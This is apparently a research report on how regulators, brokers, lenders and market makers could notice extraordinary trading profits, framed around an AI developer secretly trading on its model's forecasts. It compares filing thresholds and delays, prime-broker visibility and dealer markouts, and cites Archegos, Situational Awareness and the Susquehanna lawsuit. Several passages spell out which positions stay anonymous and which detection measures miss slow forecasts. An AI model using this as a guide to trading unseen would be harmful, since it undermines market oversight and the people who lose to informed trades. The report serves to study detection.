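Short sellers report less than buyers in the United States. In 2023, the SEC adopted a monthly report for them, Form SHO. According to AIMA, a manager would file it for any company in which its short position averaged at least $10 million or 2.5% of the shares over the month. For companies that don't file reports with the SEC, the threshold would be $500,000 on any day. The manager would file within 14 days after the end of the month, and the SEC would publish only a total for each company.

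Nobody has had to file Form SHO yet. AIMA and two other industry groups challenged the rule and a related one on share lending in court. In August 2025 a federal appeals court left both rules in place but told the SEC to reconsider their combined economic effect. That December the SEC postponed Form SHO by two years in an order published in the Federal Register (2025). The first reports will cover January 2028 and are due on February 14 of that year, according to an update to Toppan Merrill's *Navigating the new SEC Form SHO* (2024).

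Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, objected that the agency could have answered the court quickly. FindKnowDo's *SEC Delays Compliance for Short Sale and Securities Lending Rules* quotes her as saying the delay signalled that "no one should even bother with implementation". The SEC's later plans partly support her view. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a proposal, tentatively scheduled for October 2026, to make the form cheaper to comply with.

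For now, the brokerage industry's self-regulator publishes the total short position in each listed US share twice a month, but the public can't see who holds it. If an AI developer shorted the shares of several software companies because it expected its unreleased model to ruin them, no routine US filing would publicly connect the developer to those bets.

Regulators in Britain and the European Union find out much faster. In Britain, a trader must report a net short position once it reaches 0.2% of a company's share capital, and again at each further 0.1%, as HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes new rules on short selling* explains. For a company worth £10 billion, the trader must first report at £20 million. Positions held through derivatives count towards these thresholds. Each report is due by 23:59 on the next working day.

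Until July 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) named the holders of larger short positions. Under its *PS26/5*, in force since July 13, it publishes only the total short position in each company. The FCA still knows who the short sellers are, but the companies, journalists and rival traders no longer do.

The EU requires the first report on a short position sooner, at 0.1% of a company's share capital, and still publishes the holder's name at 0.5%. A trader who heavily shorted companies in Paris or Frankfurt would therefore be publicly named within days, while the same trades in London or New York could remain anonymous.

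### Family offices and companies that trade their own money

Most of these rules apply whether the money is the trader's own or someone else's. Form 13H, Schedules 13D and 13G, the futures reports and the European short-selling rules cover hedge funds, AI developers' treasury departments and individual traders.

A company that trades only its own money doesn't have to file Form PF, because it isn't advising a private fund. A family office, which manages one family's wealth, usually doesn't have to file it either. US law doesn't treat a family office as an investment adviser if it serves only the family, belongs to the family and its key employees, stays under the family's control, and doesn't offer its services to the public.

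A company that invests its own money must file Form 13F, and so must a family office that manages the family's accounts. An individual who trades only for their own account doesn't have to file, however much they own. Even when someone else manages an individual's money and files the form, the SEC can keep that individual's holdings confidential indefinitely.

An AI developer that traded its own cash would therefore not have to file the one report that must include returns, but if it were listed, it would have to include any significant trading gains in its published accounts. Employees who traded their own savings would not have to publish accounts or file Form 13F.

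Archegos Capital Management, the family office of the investor Bill Hwang, is the best-known example of how much these rules can miss. According to the SEC's 2022 complaint, its capital grew from about $1.5 billion in March 2020 to more than $36 billion in March 2021. It filed no Form PF because it was a family office. Most of its positions were swaps, so Form 13F and Schedule 13D didn't reveal them, and few people outside its banks had any idea how large it was before it collapsed that month. A jury later convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation, so Archegos isn't an example of superior forecasting. But a family office that earned its profits honestly through the same kinds of positions would have been just as hard to see.

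Regulators closed part of this gap in November 2021, when they began requiring dealers to report swaps on individual shares to databases that the SEC can search. The public can see the trades but not the names of the parties.

### One operation's first year

Suppose an AI developer sets up a subsidiary that starts trading the developer's own money on March 2, 2026. The subsidiary does not intend to influence the companies whose shares it buys.

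| Date in 2026 | What the subsidiary does | Report | Who learns its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Buys $25 million of US shares | Form 13H, normally by March 12 | SEC |
| April 30 | Holds $120 million of US shares | Form 13F, due February 16, 2027 | Everyone |
| June 10 | Passes 5% of a US company worth $600 million | Schedule 13G, due June 17 | Everyone |
| September 8 | Is short 0.3% of a British company | Report to the FCA by the end of September 9 | FCA |
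| October 1 | Shorts $50 million of a US company's shares | None, because Form SHO hasn't started | Nobody, from this position |

The SEC has the subsidiary's name within two weeks. The public gets it after three and a half months, but only because the subsidiary bought a large stake in a small company. Without that purchase, its first public US filing would come in February 2027, almost a year after it began trading, and would list its December 31 holdings but not its profit.

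If the same people had instead run a hedge fund for outside investors, their registered adviser would also have to file Form PF by April 30, 2027, assuming it managed at least $150 million at the end of December. The form would include the fund's 2026 returns, so regulators would be reading about profits up to 14 months old.

### Public and confidential reports

None of these forms requires traders to explain how they chose their trades. Schedule 13D filers must state the purpose of a purchase, but "investment" is an acceptable answer. Form PF filers must report a hedge fund's broad strategy, and a fund that used a secret model to pick its shares could truthfully report "long/short equity", as could hundreds of others. The forms can give a regulator a name and an account to ask about, and Form PF can also give it a reason to ask.

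| Report | Threshold | Normal deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | | | |
| Schedules 13D and 13G | Over 5% of a company's voting shares | Five business days; longer for some institutions | Name and holding |
| Form 13F | $100 million of certain US securities | 45 days after quarter end; first filing after year end | Name and holdings |
| EU short positions, upper level | 0.5% of a company's share capital | Next trading day | Name and position |
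| **Confidential, with published totals** | | | |
| CFTC large-trader reports | Set for each product, such as 350 crude oil contracts | Next business day | Weekly totals by type of trader |
| UK short positions | 0.2% of a company's share capital | Next working day | Total for each company |
| Form SHO, from 2028 | Monthly average of $10 million or 2.5% of a company's shares | 14 days after month end | Total for each company |
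| **Confidential** | | | |
| Form 13H | $20 million or 2 million shares in a day; $200 million or 20 million shares in a month | About ten days | Nothing |
| EU short positions, lower level | 0.1% of a company's share capital | Next trading day | Nothing about the individual position |
| Form PF | $150 million in private funds; $1.5 billion in hedge funds for quarterly filing | 120 days after year end; 60 days after quarter end for large hedge fund advisers | Nothing about individual funds |

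## What brokers and lenders check and can see

Brokers and lenders can notice extraordinary profits well before most official reports would reveal them. But they check clients to keep out criminal money and to get their loans back, and a client who is making a fortune doesn't usually threaten either aim.

### Opening the account

US rules require a broker to collect and verify an individual client's name, address, date of birth and identification number. For a company, the broker must also identify the beneficial owners, meaning each person who owns at least 25% of it and one person who controls it, such as the chief executive. This second step doesn't apply to companies listed on the main US exchanges, their majority-owned US subsidiaries, or funds run by SEC-registered advisers. A hedge fund's broker must therefore know who manages the fund, but not necessarily who invested in it.

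If an AI developer opened an account for a trading subsidiary, the broker would normally learn of the connection from the account papers. If an employee opened a personal account, the broker would probably learn of that connection too, because FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires brokers to make reasonable efforts to find out an individual customer's occupation and employer. A large retail broker could use those answers to list its customers who work for AI developers, which would make it much easier to rule out luck as an explanation for large trading profits. No rule requires brokers to compile such a list, so a regulator would have to ask for it.

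The broker may then ask where the money comes from. An AI developer can cite its cash reserves, and an employee can cite a salary or a sale of company shares. Many employees of the leading developers have become rich from their shares, so a deposit of several million dollars needn't look odd. This check covers money coming into the account, not profits made later by trading.

The broker must also understand what the account is for. Individual customers typically state their income, wealth, experience and goals, and a broker must specifically approve an account before it can trade options. The broker can later compare the account with the customer's answers, so this is the first check in which a profit can prompt a question. Suppose a customer deposits $200,000, says it is for retirement, starts buying options that expire within a week, and has $20 million by the end of the year. A compliance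 officer who compares the account with the form may well call the customer. The officer has less reason to call a hedge fund that said it would trade listed shares aggressively and made 200% by doing so, because the fund kept to its stated plan.

### Credit review and margin

A fund that wants to borrow heavily also faces a credit review. The prime broker's credit officers look at its assets, track record, strategy, staff and risk controls, and decide how much the bank could afford to lend it.

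The reasons banks gave for turning away Situational Awareness show that credit officers worry about losing money. Hedgeweek's *Silicon Valley investors still backing Aschenbrenner despite hedge fund turmoil* reports that Barclays declined because the fund had put so much into one sector, and that Morgan Stanley declined at launch partly because the fund's founder had little experience running a hedge fund. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that Jefferies had doubts about the fund's hedging. By July 2026, after the fund's enormous gains, Morgan Stanley had changed its mind and was preparing to take it on. The report doesn't say that the gains persuaded the bank, but a client with more money can pledge more collateral and pay more fees.

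Federal Reserve margin rules let a broker lend up to half the price of most listed shares, and FINRA then requires the client's own stake to stay above 25% of the position's value. Large funds usually get looser terms based on the estimated risk of the whole portfolio, or they use swaps, where the bank has more freedom to set the collateral.

A large profit can weaken a lender's protection. Suppose a fund enters a swap on $100 million of shares and posts $10 million as collateral, and the shares then double. The bank pays the fund its $100 million gain. The swap now covers $200 million of shares, but the collateral is still $10 million, which is 5% of the position instead of 10%. If the shares then fall 10%, the fund owes the bank $20 million, twice its collateral.

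A careful bank therefore recalculates the margin as the position grows, and in this example it would ask for another $10 million. This is the second point at which a profit can prompt a question, in this case about collateral. The bank has little reason to resent the client's gain, because the shares it normally holds as protection have gained as much.

### Monitoring and suspicious activity reports

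Once trading begins, the lender's risk staff value the client's positions every day and estimate how much those positions would lose in a crash. A commentary from Interactive Brokers, a large brokerage, describes prime brokers as relatively passive while a client's shares are rising. They earn interest and fees from a customer whose finances are improving, and they step in when the collateral loses value.

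Compliance staff look for signs of crime instead. A US broker must file a suspicious activity report on transactions totalling at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or the client is trying to disguise that it does.
- The client is trying to evade anti-money-laundering rules.
- The client is using the broker to commit a crime.
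- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the client, and the broker can find no reasonable explanation.

The broker must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, within 30 days of first detecting the facts that call for one, or 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. Telling the client about the report is illegal. Law enforcement agencies and financial regulators can search FinCEN's database, but FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in its 2023 financial year, so filing one doesn't guarantee that an investigator will read it soon.

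A profit, however large, is not on that list. A profitable trader is most likely to fall under the last ground, or under suspicion of insider trading. FINRA's published warning signs include a large purchase or sale shortly before news that moves the price. A model that was good at forecasting company news would make such trades repeatedly. The broker might then report the correct account but mistakenly suspect a leak. That would count as notice in the sense used here, and it could lead to an inquiry, but investigators would start by looking for an informant.

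At least one bank has reported an investment manager because the returns looked too good. JPMorgan was the main bank of Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, and had also invested its own money in funds that invested with him. In October 2008, two months before Madoff confessed, it told the British authorities that his results were so far and so consistently ahead of his peers' as to "appear too good to be true". It withdrew most of its own money but filed no report in the United States, according to the facts it accepted in a $1.7 billion settlement with federal prosecutors in 2014.

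JPMorgan's staff correctly suspected that Madoff's profits were fake, because he wasn't making the trades he claimed. A prime broker rarely has that worry about trades it finances, since it holds the shares and can see that the gains are real. When the profits are real, the bank lacks what has been the best reason to report a profitable client.

Hedge fund advisers don't yet have to file these reports themselves. In 2024 FinCEN adopted a rule requiring SEC-registered advisers, and some exempt from registration, to run anti-money-laundering programmes and report suspicious activity from January 2026. It has since postponed the rule to January 1, 2028, and said it would reconsider the rule's scope. The rule would help the authorities learn whose money is in a fund, but it would do less to expose unusual profits, because the adviser making them would also be the one filing the reports. It also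 wouldn't cover most family offices, or an AI developer that trades only its own cash.

### What a prime broker can see

A prime broker sees much of what Form 13F leaves out. It knows about a client's short positions because it lent the shares, about swaps because it is on the other side of them, and about borrowing because it made the loan. With daily values for everything it finances, it can calculate the Sharpe ratio of that part of the client's portfolio within months. It can also compare the client with others. *15岁上哥大，24岁握200亿美金* (胡, Tencent News, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs data showing that Asian stock-picking hedge funds had lost an average of 18.6% in July 2026 as of the 28th. A bank that can calculate such an average before the month ends should easily spot a client whose returns are far above it.

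This view is much less complete if the fund uses several lenders, as most large funds do. Suppose a fund keeps $500 million with each of two prime brokers, holding the shares it likes at one and its short positions at the other. In a rising market, the first broker sees a gain of $400 million, or 80%, and the second sees a loss of $250 million, or 50%. The whole fund has made $150 million, or 15%. If the market falls the next year, the two brokers might see the opposite results while the fund makes 15% again. Each broker sees wild swings and can't tell from its own records that the fund's overall returns are steady. The first broker may also think the client is extraordinary after the first year, when most of the gain it saw went to cover losses at the other broker.

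Lenders know about this problem and ask clients for figures on the whole fund, such as total assets, monthly returns and total borrowing. Most of these figures come from the fund or the company that keeps its accounts. Another prime broker won't normally share its client's positions, so a lender has few ways to check the figures independently.

### Whether brokers pass on what they learn

A broker that notices a client's success might tell other clients instead of the authorities. Di Maggio, Franzoni and colleagues (2019), in *The Relevance of Broker Networks for Information Diffusion in the Stock Market*, looked for signs of this in records of individual trades by institutional investors. They picked out large, well-informed trades and checked what the same broker's other clients did in the following days. Those clients were more likely to trade in the same direction, particularly at brokers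 with many connections, and earned higher returns by doing so. The broker's best clients and its affiliated fund managers were among the first to follow.

A companion study, *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage* (Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues, 2019), examined funds that had to sell in a hurry. It covered 485 liquidations between 1999 and 2014, averaging $377 million of sales across 23 stocks, according to Dealbreaker's *In The Dog-Eat-Dog World Of Asset Management, Prime Brokers Are Vultures* (2017). The study compared the best clients of the brokers handling the sales with clients of brokers that weren't involved. Clients whose brokers knew about a liquidation were more likely to sell alongside the struggling fund than to buy from it. Those clients made about 0.25% over ten days, and the struggling fund's selling costs rose by about 40%.

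Researchers have also found signs that prime brokers pass information to hedge funds. Kumar, Mullally and colleagues (2020), in *Prime (Information) Brokerage*, studied banks that both lent to companies and served hedge funds. Before news of a loan came out, hedge funds connected to the lending bank made unusually large trades in the borrower's shares, and these trades did better than the funds' other trades. This is evidence that banks leak what they know about corporate borrowers, but it doesn't show whether they leak what their clients are buying.

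These studies infer leaks from who traded, when, and through which broker, because they could not observe anyone passing on a secret. Clients of the same broker may also trade alike because they read the same research. *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012) tested whether clients traded on their investment banks' inside knowledge before takeovers and earnings news, and found little evidence that they did. The fire-sale result seems the most convincing because it compares brokers that handled a particular liquidation with brokers that did not.

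If brokers leak their clients' trades, others could start copying a trader with a secret model long before any official asks questions. The imitators would know what the trader was buying but not why, and they would have good reason to keep quiet. Their orders would push prices further and reduce the trader's profits. Those orders might also make the trading before a news announcement large enough for a surveillance team to notice.

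### Archegos

Archegos, Bill Hwang's family office, barely appeared in public filings, but its banks watched it grow. In March 2021 the handful of American and Chinese shares it had bet on fell, Archegos couldn't meet its margin calls, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The bank's board had outside lawyers investigate and published the result as the *Credit Suisse Group Special Committee of the Board of Directors Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). The report is an unusually frank account of how a lender responds to a client who keeps making money.

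Credit Suisse knew that Hwang's previous fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012 and settled insider trading claims with the SEC, but it kept him as a client without much extra scrutiny. Its systems also showed that Archegos had far exceeded its risk limits. By August 2020, the bank estimated that it could lose over $500 million to Archegos in bad conditions, against a limit of $20 million. Staff discussed these breaches repeatedly and let them continue.

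The margin terms made matters worse. In 2019, Credit Suisse agreed to Archegos's request for lower margins on its swaps, about 7.5% of each position's starting value. The bank didn't raise the amount as the shares went up, so with every gain the margin covered a smaller share of the position, as in the example above. In February 2021 the bank proposed margins that would adjust, but Archegos put off discussing them and cancelled five calls in the five business days before it defaulted. Between March 11 and 19, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion, most of it gains on the swaps. The contract allowed the bank to demand more collateral, which would have offset at least part of that sum.

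Credit Suisse knew that other banks were also financing Archegos, but it never found out how large the combined positions were. The SEC says they peaked at more than $160 billion. Asking Archegos might not have been enough, because it lied to its banks about its portfolio as part of Hwang's fraud.

The bank also failed to press the obvious question of how Archegos's capital had grown so fast, even though doing so was in the bank's own interest. Much of the gain came from Archegos driving up the shares with its own purchases. A lender that understood this would have seen that the gains would vanish once the buying stopped.

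Incentives help explain why. Archegos brought in less than $20 million of revenue in 2020, tiny compared with the eventual loss, but staff hoped for more and worried about losing a valued client. The person managing the prime brokerage's risk had previously worked in sales, where Archegos was one of the accounts. The committee found no fraud by employees, but concluded that the business had "focused on maximizing short-term profits" and had enabled the client's risk-taking.

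In December 2021, the Federal Reserve reminded banks to find out a fund's size, borrowing, largest positions and number of prime brokers, and to be wary of clients who won't disclose this. A bank that follows this guidance will know much more about how its client could fail, but it needn't find out how the client chooses its trades.

### Situational Awareness

Situational Awareness is a more recent test, with a different kind of client. Leopold Aschenbrenner launched it in July 2024, after leaving OpenAI and publishing a 165-page essay arguing that AI would advance much faster than most people expected. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness seeks fresh capital after tech sell-off* lists Jane Street and the founders of the payments company Stripe, Patrick and John Collison, among the backers.

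The fund bought shares in chipmakers, data centre operators and power companies because Aschenbrenner thought, and had said publicly, that the AI boom would need them. When the shares rose, everyone had an explanation for the profits. If the profits had instead come from secret AI trading, a lender might have had no such explanation and more reason to ask for one, so the banks' behaviour here is only a rough guide to how they would treat a secret AI operation.

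The fund made 47% in the first half of 2025, when it managed about $2 billion, according to Longterm Wiki's *Situational Awareness LP*. By the spring of 2026 it managed more than $20 billion. In the investor letter that announced the 439% return, the fund also claimed a return of 1,551% since launch, according to 胡. A regulatory filing in June listed only eight employees.

Reports still disagree about how large the fund became. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) calls it a $24 billion fund, while *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) puts its peak at nearly twice that. Dina cites a third figure, over $30 billion, with tens of billions more in loans. Reporters with good sources couldn't settle the fund's size even after the collapse, so outsiders could hardly have known it before.

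Admirers combed through the fund's quarterly filings for shares to buy, though, and even a late filing made news. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the fund had missed the May deadline for its Form 13F, and that most of the attention went to its huge positions in put options on chip shares, which gain value when the shares fall. The filing showed holdings as of the end of March, and chip shares had rallied since then, so a reader could easily have guessed that the fund was losing money, but two months later it announced a 439% return.

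Goldman Sachs earned more than $200 million in fees from Situational Awareness in 2026, and the fund became its largest hedge fund client in prime brokerage, according to Hedgeweek's *Goldman earned fees of over $200m from Situational Awareness*. The fees were over ten times what Credit Suisse made from Archegos in 2020. Brown's complaint that the lenders stood aside may be slightly unfair. 胡 relays a report that at least one prime broker had put the fund on a watch list because its holdings were concentrated and volatile, and had asked for more collateral several times over the previous year. If so, a lender noticed something unusual while the fund was doing well and acted on it. It was concerned about the size of the possible losses, and nothing in the report suggests that it asked how the fund picked its shares.

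The losses came in July 2026. According to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. At three dollars of borrowing, a 10% fall in the shares costs a fund 40% of its own money. Chip and data centre shares fell much further than that, and Faber says the software shares the fund had bet against rose. Margin calls forced the fund to sell, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders worked out what it owned and sold those shares short. They could have learned much of this from public filings, so their trades aren't evidence that a broker leaked the fund's holdings.

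Outsiders recognised the distress within hours. On July 29, a representative of the fund telephoned David Mann, who runs a family office, and offered him part of its stake in Anthropic if he could complete the deal overnight. Mann immediately concluded that Aschenbrenner "was being forced to sell" (Dina, 2026, *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*). Other investors had 12 hours to decide on an offer at 20% below the going price. Despite that article's title, Roytburg reports that the deal fell apart and the fund kept the stake. Before the market opened on July 30, Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares, a portfolio worth about $16 billion, for over 10% less than their market value. The money went to repay the lenders.

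Sen and Saini (2026) saw the letter in which Aschenbrenner told investors that the portfolio had fallen 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year. An investor who had put in $100 at the start of January would have had $539 at the end of June and about $180 a month later. The July loss was one of the year's most notorious, but by the end of September the portfolio was up 88.5% for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

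Nobody has reported a regulator asking questions while the fund was winning. The first known inquiry is the SEC's, which became public on August 24 with news that it had subpoenaed four of the fund's lenders. Dina reports that the agency also told them to preserve any information they held. Regulators often keep early inquiries confidential, so an earlier one may have gone unreported. The SEC may also have had a record of some of the gains, because a hedge fund adviser of this size would normally have had to file Form PF, including the fund's returns for January to March, by the end of May.

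Other regulators also acted after losses. In September, Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks’ trading-firm exposures* reported that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England were looking harder at banks' dealings with large trading firms. Jane Street's July loss prompted this scrutiny, though the firm's record revenue had brought no comparable reaction. Bad bets on Asian shares had also contributed to the loss, according to Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*.

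JPMorgan stopped lending to Situational Awareness after July, but Goldman kept it as a client. By November Aschenbrenner was discussing new loans with prime brokers, including Jefferies, which had once turned the fund down. The fund now has about 30 employees and is looking for a chief risk officer.

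## How the firms on the losing side react

Market makers worry about customers who win too often, because those customers' profits may be the market makers' losses. Market makers were looking for such customers long before anyone worried about secret AI. When they find one, they mostly just change their prices, and outsiders rarely hear about it.

### What a market maker learns from an order

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) shows how a market maker can protect itself without knowing who is informed. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $90 or $110, with equal odds, and one trader in ten knows which. The other nine are equally likely to buy or sell, for unrelated reasons such as needing cash. Competition keeps the market maker from charging more than it needs to break even.

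If the market maker sold at $100, it would lose money, because informed traders buy only when the share is worth $110. On average, one buyer in ten is informed. At $101, the market maker loses $9 to that buyer and gains an average of $1 from each of the other nine, so it breaks even. By the same reasoning, it pays sellers $99. The $2 gap comes entirely from the risk of dealing with someone better informed. If three traders in ten knew the value, the prices would be $103 and $97.

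Each order also changes the market maker's estimate. After one purchase, the probability that the share is worth $110 rises from 50% to 55%, and a second purchase raises it to about 60%. Once the market maker has seen ten more purchases than sales, the probability is 88% and its estimate of the value is $107.63. The estimate is then most of the way to the true value of $110, without anyone having identified a trader or flagged one as unusual.

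Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, asked how much an informed trader would choose to buy. His simplest version has one round of trading:

1. The informed trader learns the share's true value, v. Everyone else expects it to be p₀, and the standard deviation of the true value around p₀ is σᵥ.
2. The informed trader orders x shares. Uninformed traders order u shares in total, a random number that averages zero and has standard deviation σᵤ. Negative numbers are sales.
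3. Market makers see only the sum, x + u, and set the price at their best estimate of the value.

If v and u follow normal distributions, there is an equilibrium in which the price rises in a straight line with net buying:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u), where λ = σᵥ ÷ 2σᵤ

The informed trader's expected profit is x(v − p₀ − λx). Each extra share adds to the position but raises the price of all the others, so the best order is x = (v − p₀) ÷ 2λ. On average, that order moves the price halfway to the true value. Averaged over everything the trader might learn, the expected profit is

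σᵥσᵤ ÷ 2

Suppose σᵥ is $2 and σᵤ is 100,000 shares, so λ is $1 per 100,000 shares. A trader who learns that the share is worth $2 more than everyone else thinks buys 100,000 shares, pushes the price up by $1 on average, and expects to make $100,000. If σᵤ were four times as large, the trader would buy 400,000 shares, still push the price up by $1 on average, and expect to make $400,000. Market makers would move the price less per share because, with more uninformed orders arriving, any given order is weaker evidence of information.

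Strictly, σᵤ measures the imbalance between uninformed purchases and sales, which grows more slowly than total volume. If uninformed traders act independently, four times as many of them produce twice the imbalance and so twice the profit for the informed trader. Kyle's linear price impact doesn't match the square-root law described earlier, but that law also makes a given forecast worth more in a busier share. A watcher should therefore expect a secret model's largest profits to come from heavily traded markets, where each order stands out least.

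The market makers in Kyle's model lose nothing on average, because they set prices that allow for the informed trader. The uninformed traders pay the whole profit. In the example they lose $100,000 between them, and if there are thousands of them, none is likely to notice. A market maker loses money only if it has underestimated how much its customers know. That could easily happen when a secret model first starts trading, and the losses would continue until the market maker adjusted its prices.

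### How dealers measure their customers

Market makers don't know what proportion of their customers are informed, so they measure how the price moves after each trade, which they call a markout. Suppose the midpoint between a market maker's buying and selling prices is $100.00, and a customer buys 10,000 shares at $100.02. The market maker seems to have earned 2 cents a share, or $200. Five minutes later the midpoint is $100.10. At that price, the market maker has lost 8 cents a share, or $800.

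One such trade means little because prices move all the time. Market makers therefore average the markouts over many trades, at intervals that may range from under a second to a day or more.

How quickly a customer stands out depends on how soon the forecasts come true. A $100 share that typically moves 2% a day moves about 23 cents in five minutes. If the price moves an average of 5 cents in a customer's favour in that time, the test statistic used earlier reaches 3 after about 185 independent trades. At ten trades a day, that takes less than four weeks.

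Suppose the customer's forecasts take a month to come true and earn an average of 5%. The share typically moves about 9% in a month, so the market maker needs about 30 independent trades to tell skill from luck, which takes two and a half years at one trade a month. The market maker also has little reason to keep count, because it usually closes a share position within minutes or hours, so someone else bears the loss when the forecast comes true.

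Market makers are well placed to notice a model that predicts prices over the next few minutes but may never notice one that forecasts a quarter ahead. Firms that sell options are more exposed to longer-range forecasts because they may hold the risk until the contract expires.

A dealer that decides a customer is too well informed can quote that customer worse prices, offer fewer shares at each price, or stop trading with them. Many currency dealers also reserve the right, called last look, to reject a trade in the brief moment after the customer accepts the price. A customer who gets these responses from several dealers has been noticed by them, but the authorities may know nothing about it.

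Some dealers want informed customers. In *Information Chasing versus Adverse Selection*, Pinter, Wang and Zou (2022) found that better-informed clients got better prices in British bond trading. They argue that a dealer who trades with such a client learns where prices are heading and can set better quotes for everyone else. Such a dealer might welcome business from an operation with a secret model, and would not want to tell anyone about it.

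### When the usual measures miss informed buyers

Researchers often use the gap between buying and selling prices, and estimates of Kyle's λ, to measure adverse selection. If the Glosten-Milgrom and Kyle models described real markets well, that gap would widen when more informed traders were active, and regulators could watch both measures for signs of informed trading without seeing anyone's account.

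Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015), in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, tested this on investors who file Schedule 13D, which lists a buyer's trades over the 60 days before the filing. Many filers are activists who intend to press the company for changes, and the share price tends to jump when they announce themselves. Until then, their plans are valuable private information, and they can generally trade on it legally.

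The researchers collected 3,126 filings from 1994 to 2010 and compared the days when filers traded with the other days in the same 60-day periods. The shares beat the market by about 0.6% on the filers' trading days and roughly matched it on the other days. But measures of adverse selection were lower on the filers' trading days. Estimates of λ were nearly 30% lower, and the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower.

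Collin-Dufresne and Fos offer two explanations. Filers tended to buy when the shares were easy to trade, for instance because other investors were trading heavily. In Kyle's formula, more uninformed trading (a larger σᵤ) lowers price impact (λ), so an informed trader who picks busy days trades when price impact is low. Filers also used limit orders, which are standing offers to buy at a stated price. When a seller accepts one, the usual methods classify the trade as a sale because the seller acted last, so they can record an informed purchase as selling pressure.

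The result might not apply to urgent trades, because an activist can wait weeks for a good day to buy, while someone who knows what a company will announce tomorrow can't. *Chasing Private Information* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2019) looked at more than 5,000 trades from insider trading cases. Volume and volatility in both shares and options were unusually high on the days of those trades, but the gap between buying and selling prices was again narrower. *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?* (Ahern, 2020) also used illegal trades and separated them by how long the information stayed valuable. An imbalance between buying and selling was one of the few reliable signs when the information was short-lived, but none of the standard measures worked when it was long-lived.

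The two later studies mostly cover people who got caught, and those who escaped may have traded differently. Still, all three studies suggest that a market-wide alarm based on the gap between prices would miss many informed traders, particularly those with slow forecasts. Unusual volume is a better clue, but finding out who is responsible requires individual account records.

### Anonymous exchanges and dealer markets

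Whether the losing firm can identify the winner depends on where they traded. In a dealer market, unlike on an exchange, a customer asks a dealer for a price, and the dealer knows who is asking. Much of the trading in currencies, corporate bonds and swaps works this way.

| | Anonymous exchange | Dealer market |
|---|---|---|
| What the market maker sees | Price, size and time | The customer's name and past trades as well |
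| Usual response to repeated losses | Worse prices for everyone | Worse prices, smaller size or refusal for that customer |
| Who can identify the customer | The customer's broker, or a regulator with access to its records | The dealer |

Brokers send most small investors' orders for US shares straight to market makers, who know which broker sent each order but usually not which customer placed it. Market makers pay many brokers for these orders because small investors rarely know anything that others don't. If one broker's orders began to lose a market maker money, the market maker could complain to the broker, which could look up the account.

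A dealer can track how profitable a customer's trades are, but only the trades made with that dealer. An operation that spreads its business among ten dealers may look only moderately skilled to each of them. On an exchange, a market maker may see a much larger share of the losses without knowing who caused them.

### The Susquehanna lawsuit

In 2026 Susquehanna, one of the largest market makers in US options, lost over $70 million to customers it couldn't identify and went to court to find out who they were. The SEC and federal prosecutors bring most insider trading cases, so a suit by a losing counterparty was unusual.

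The trades concerned two Nasdaq-listed online brokerages, Futu and UP Fintech (also known as Tiger Brokers). On May 22, eight Chinese government bodies announced a crackdown on unauthorised offshore investment services. About ten minutes later, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) announced penalties against both companies. Both stocks fell by more than 30%.

Caixin's *U.S. Firm Sues Over $100 Million Insider Trading* (2026) reports that, according to Susquehanna, the traders spent $12 million between May 7 and 21 on short-term put options, betting that the shares would fall. The news turned this into a profit of more than $100 million. The Inquirer's *How unknown Chinese ‘insider traders’ cost Jeff Yass’ firm* reports that the traders bought about 200,000 options, many times the usual volume, and that these purchases made up most of the trading in those options at the time.

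In one example from Bloomberg's *China keeping close eye on Susquehanna case against alleged insider traders*, a trader bought options to sell Futu shares at $102.45 two days before the announcement, when the shares traded above $124. The options had nine days left and cost about $1.50 per share. Their price reached $14 on May 22.

The traders as a group multiplied their stake by about nine, which doesn't rule out luck, since by the rule given earlier up to one in nine fairly priced bets could do as well. Susquehanna relied instead on the timing, size and type of the trades. The buyers had bought far more options than people normally did, of a kind that would probably expire worthless unless the shares fell sharply within weeks. The company argued that only inside information could plausibly explain this, and suggested that the leak came from Chinese regulators or from staff at the two brokerages.

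Susquehanna filed its complaint in Manhattan on June 29, 38 days after the crackdown, against 100 "John Does", a placeholder for unidentified defendants. That same day, Judge Arun Subramanian froze the suspected accounts at Interactive Brokers and at the platforms of Futu and UP Fintech. He also allowed Susquehanna to subpoena brokers' records, which moved the firm from notice to inquiry, in the terms used here.

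Semafor's *Susquehanna seeks $70M for insider trading* (2026) reports Susquehanna's claim that most of the trades went through Interactive Brokers. The broker said it had been cooperating since the trades were identified, including by freezing accounts. The freeze gave the traders a reason to come forward. By mid-July, the first account holders had done so to ask for their money, according to Caixin's *富途、老虎内幕交易案首批被告现身 神秘抢跑者究竟是谁？* (2026).

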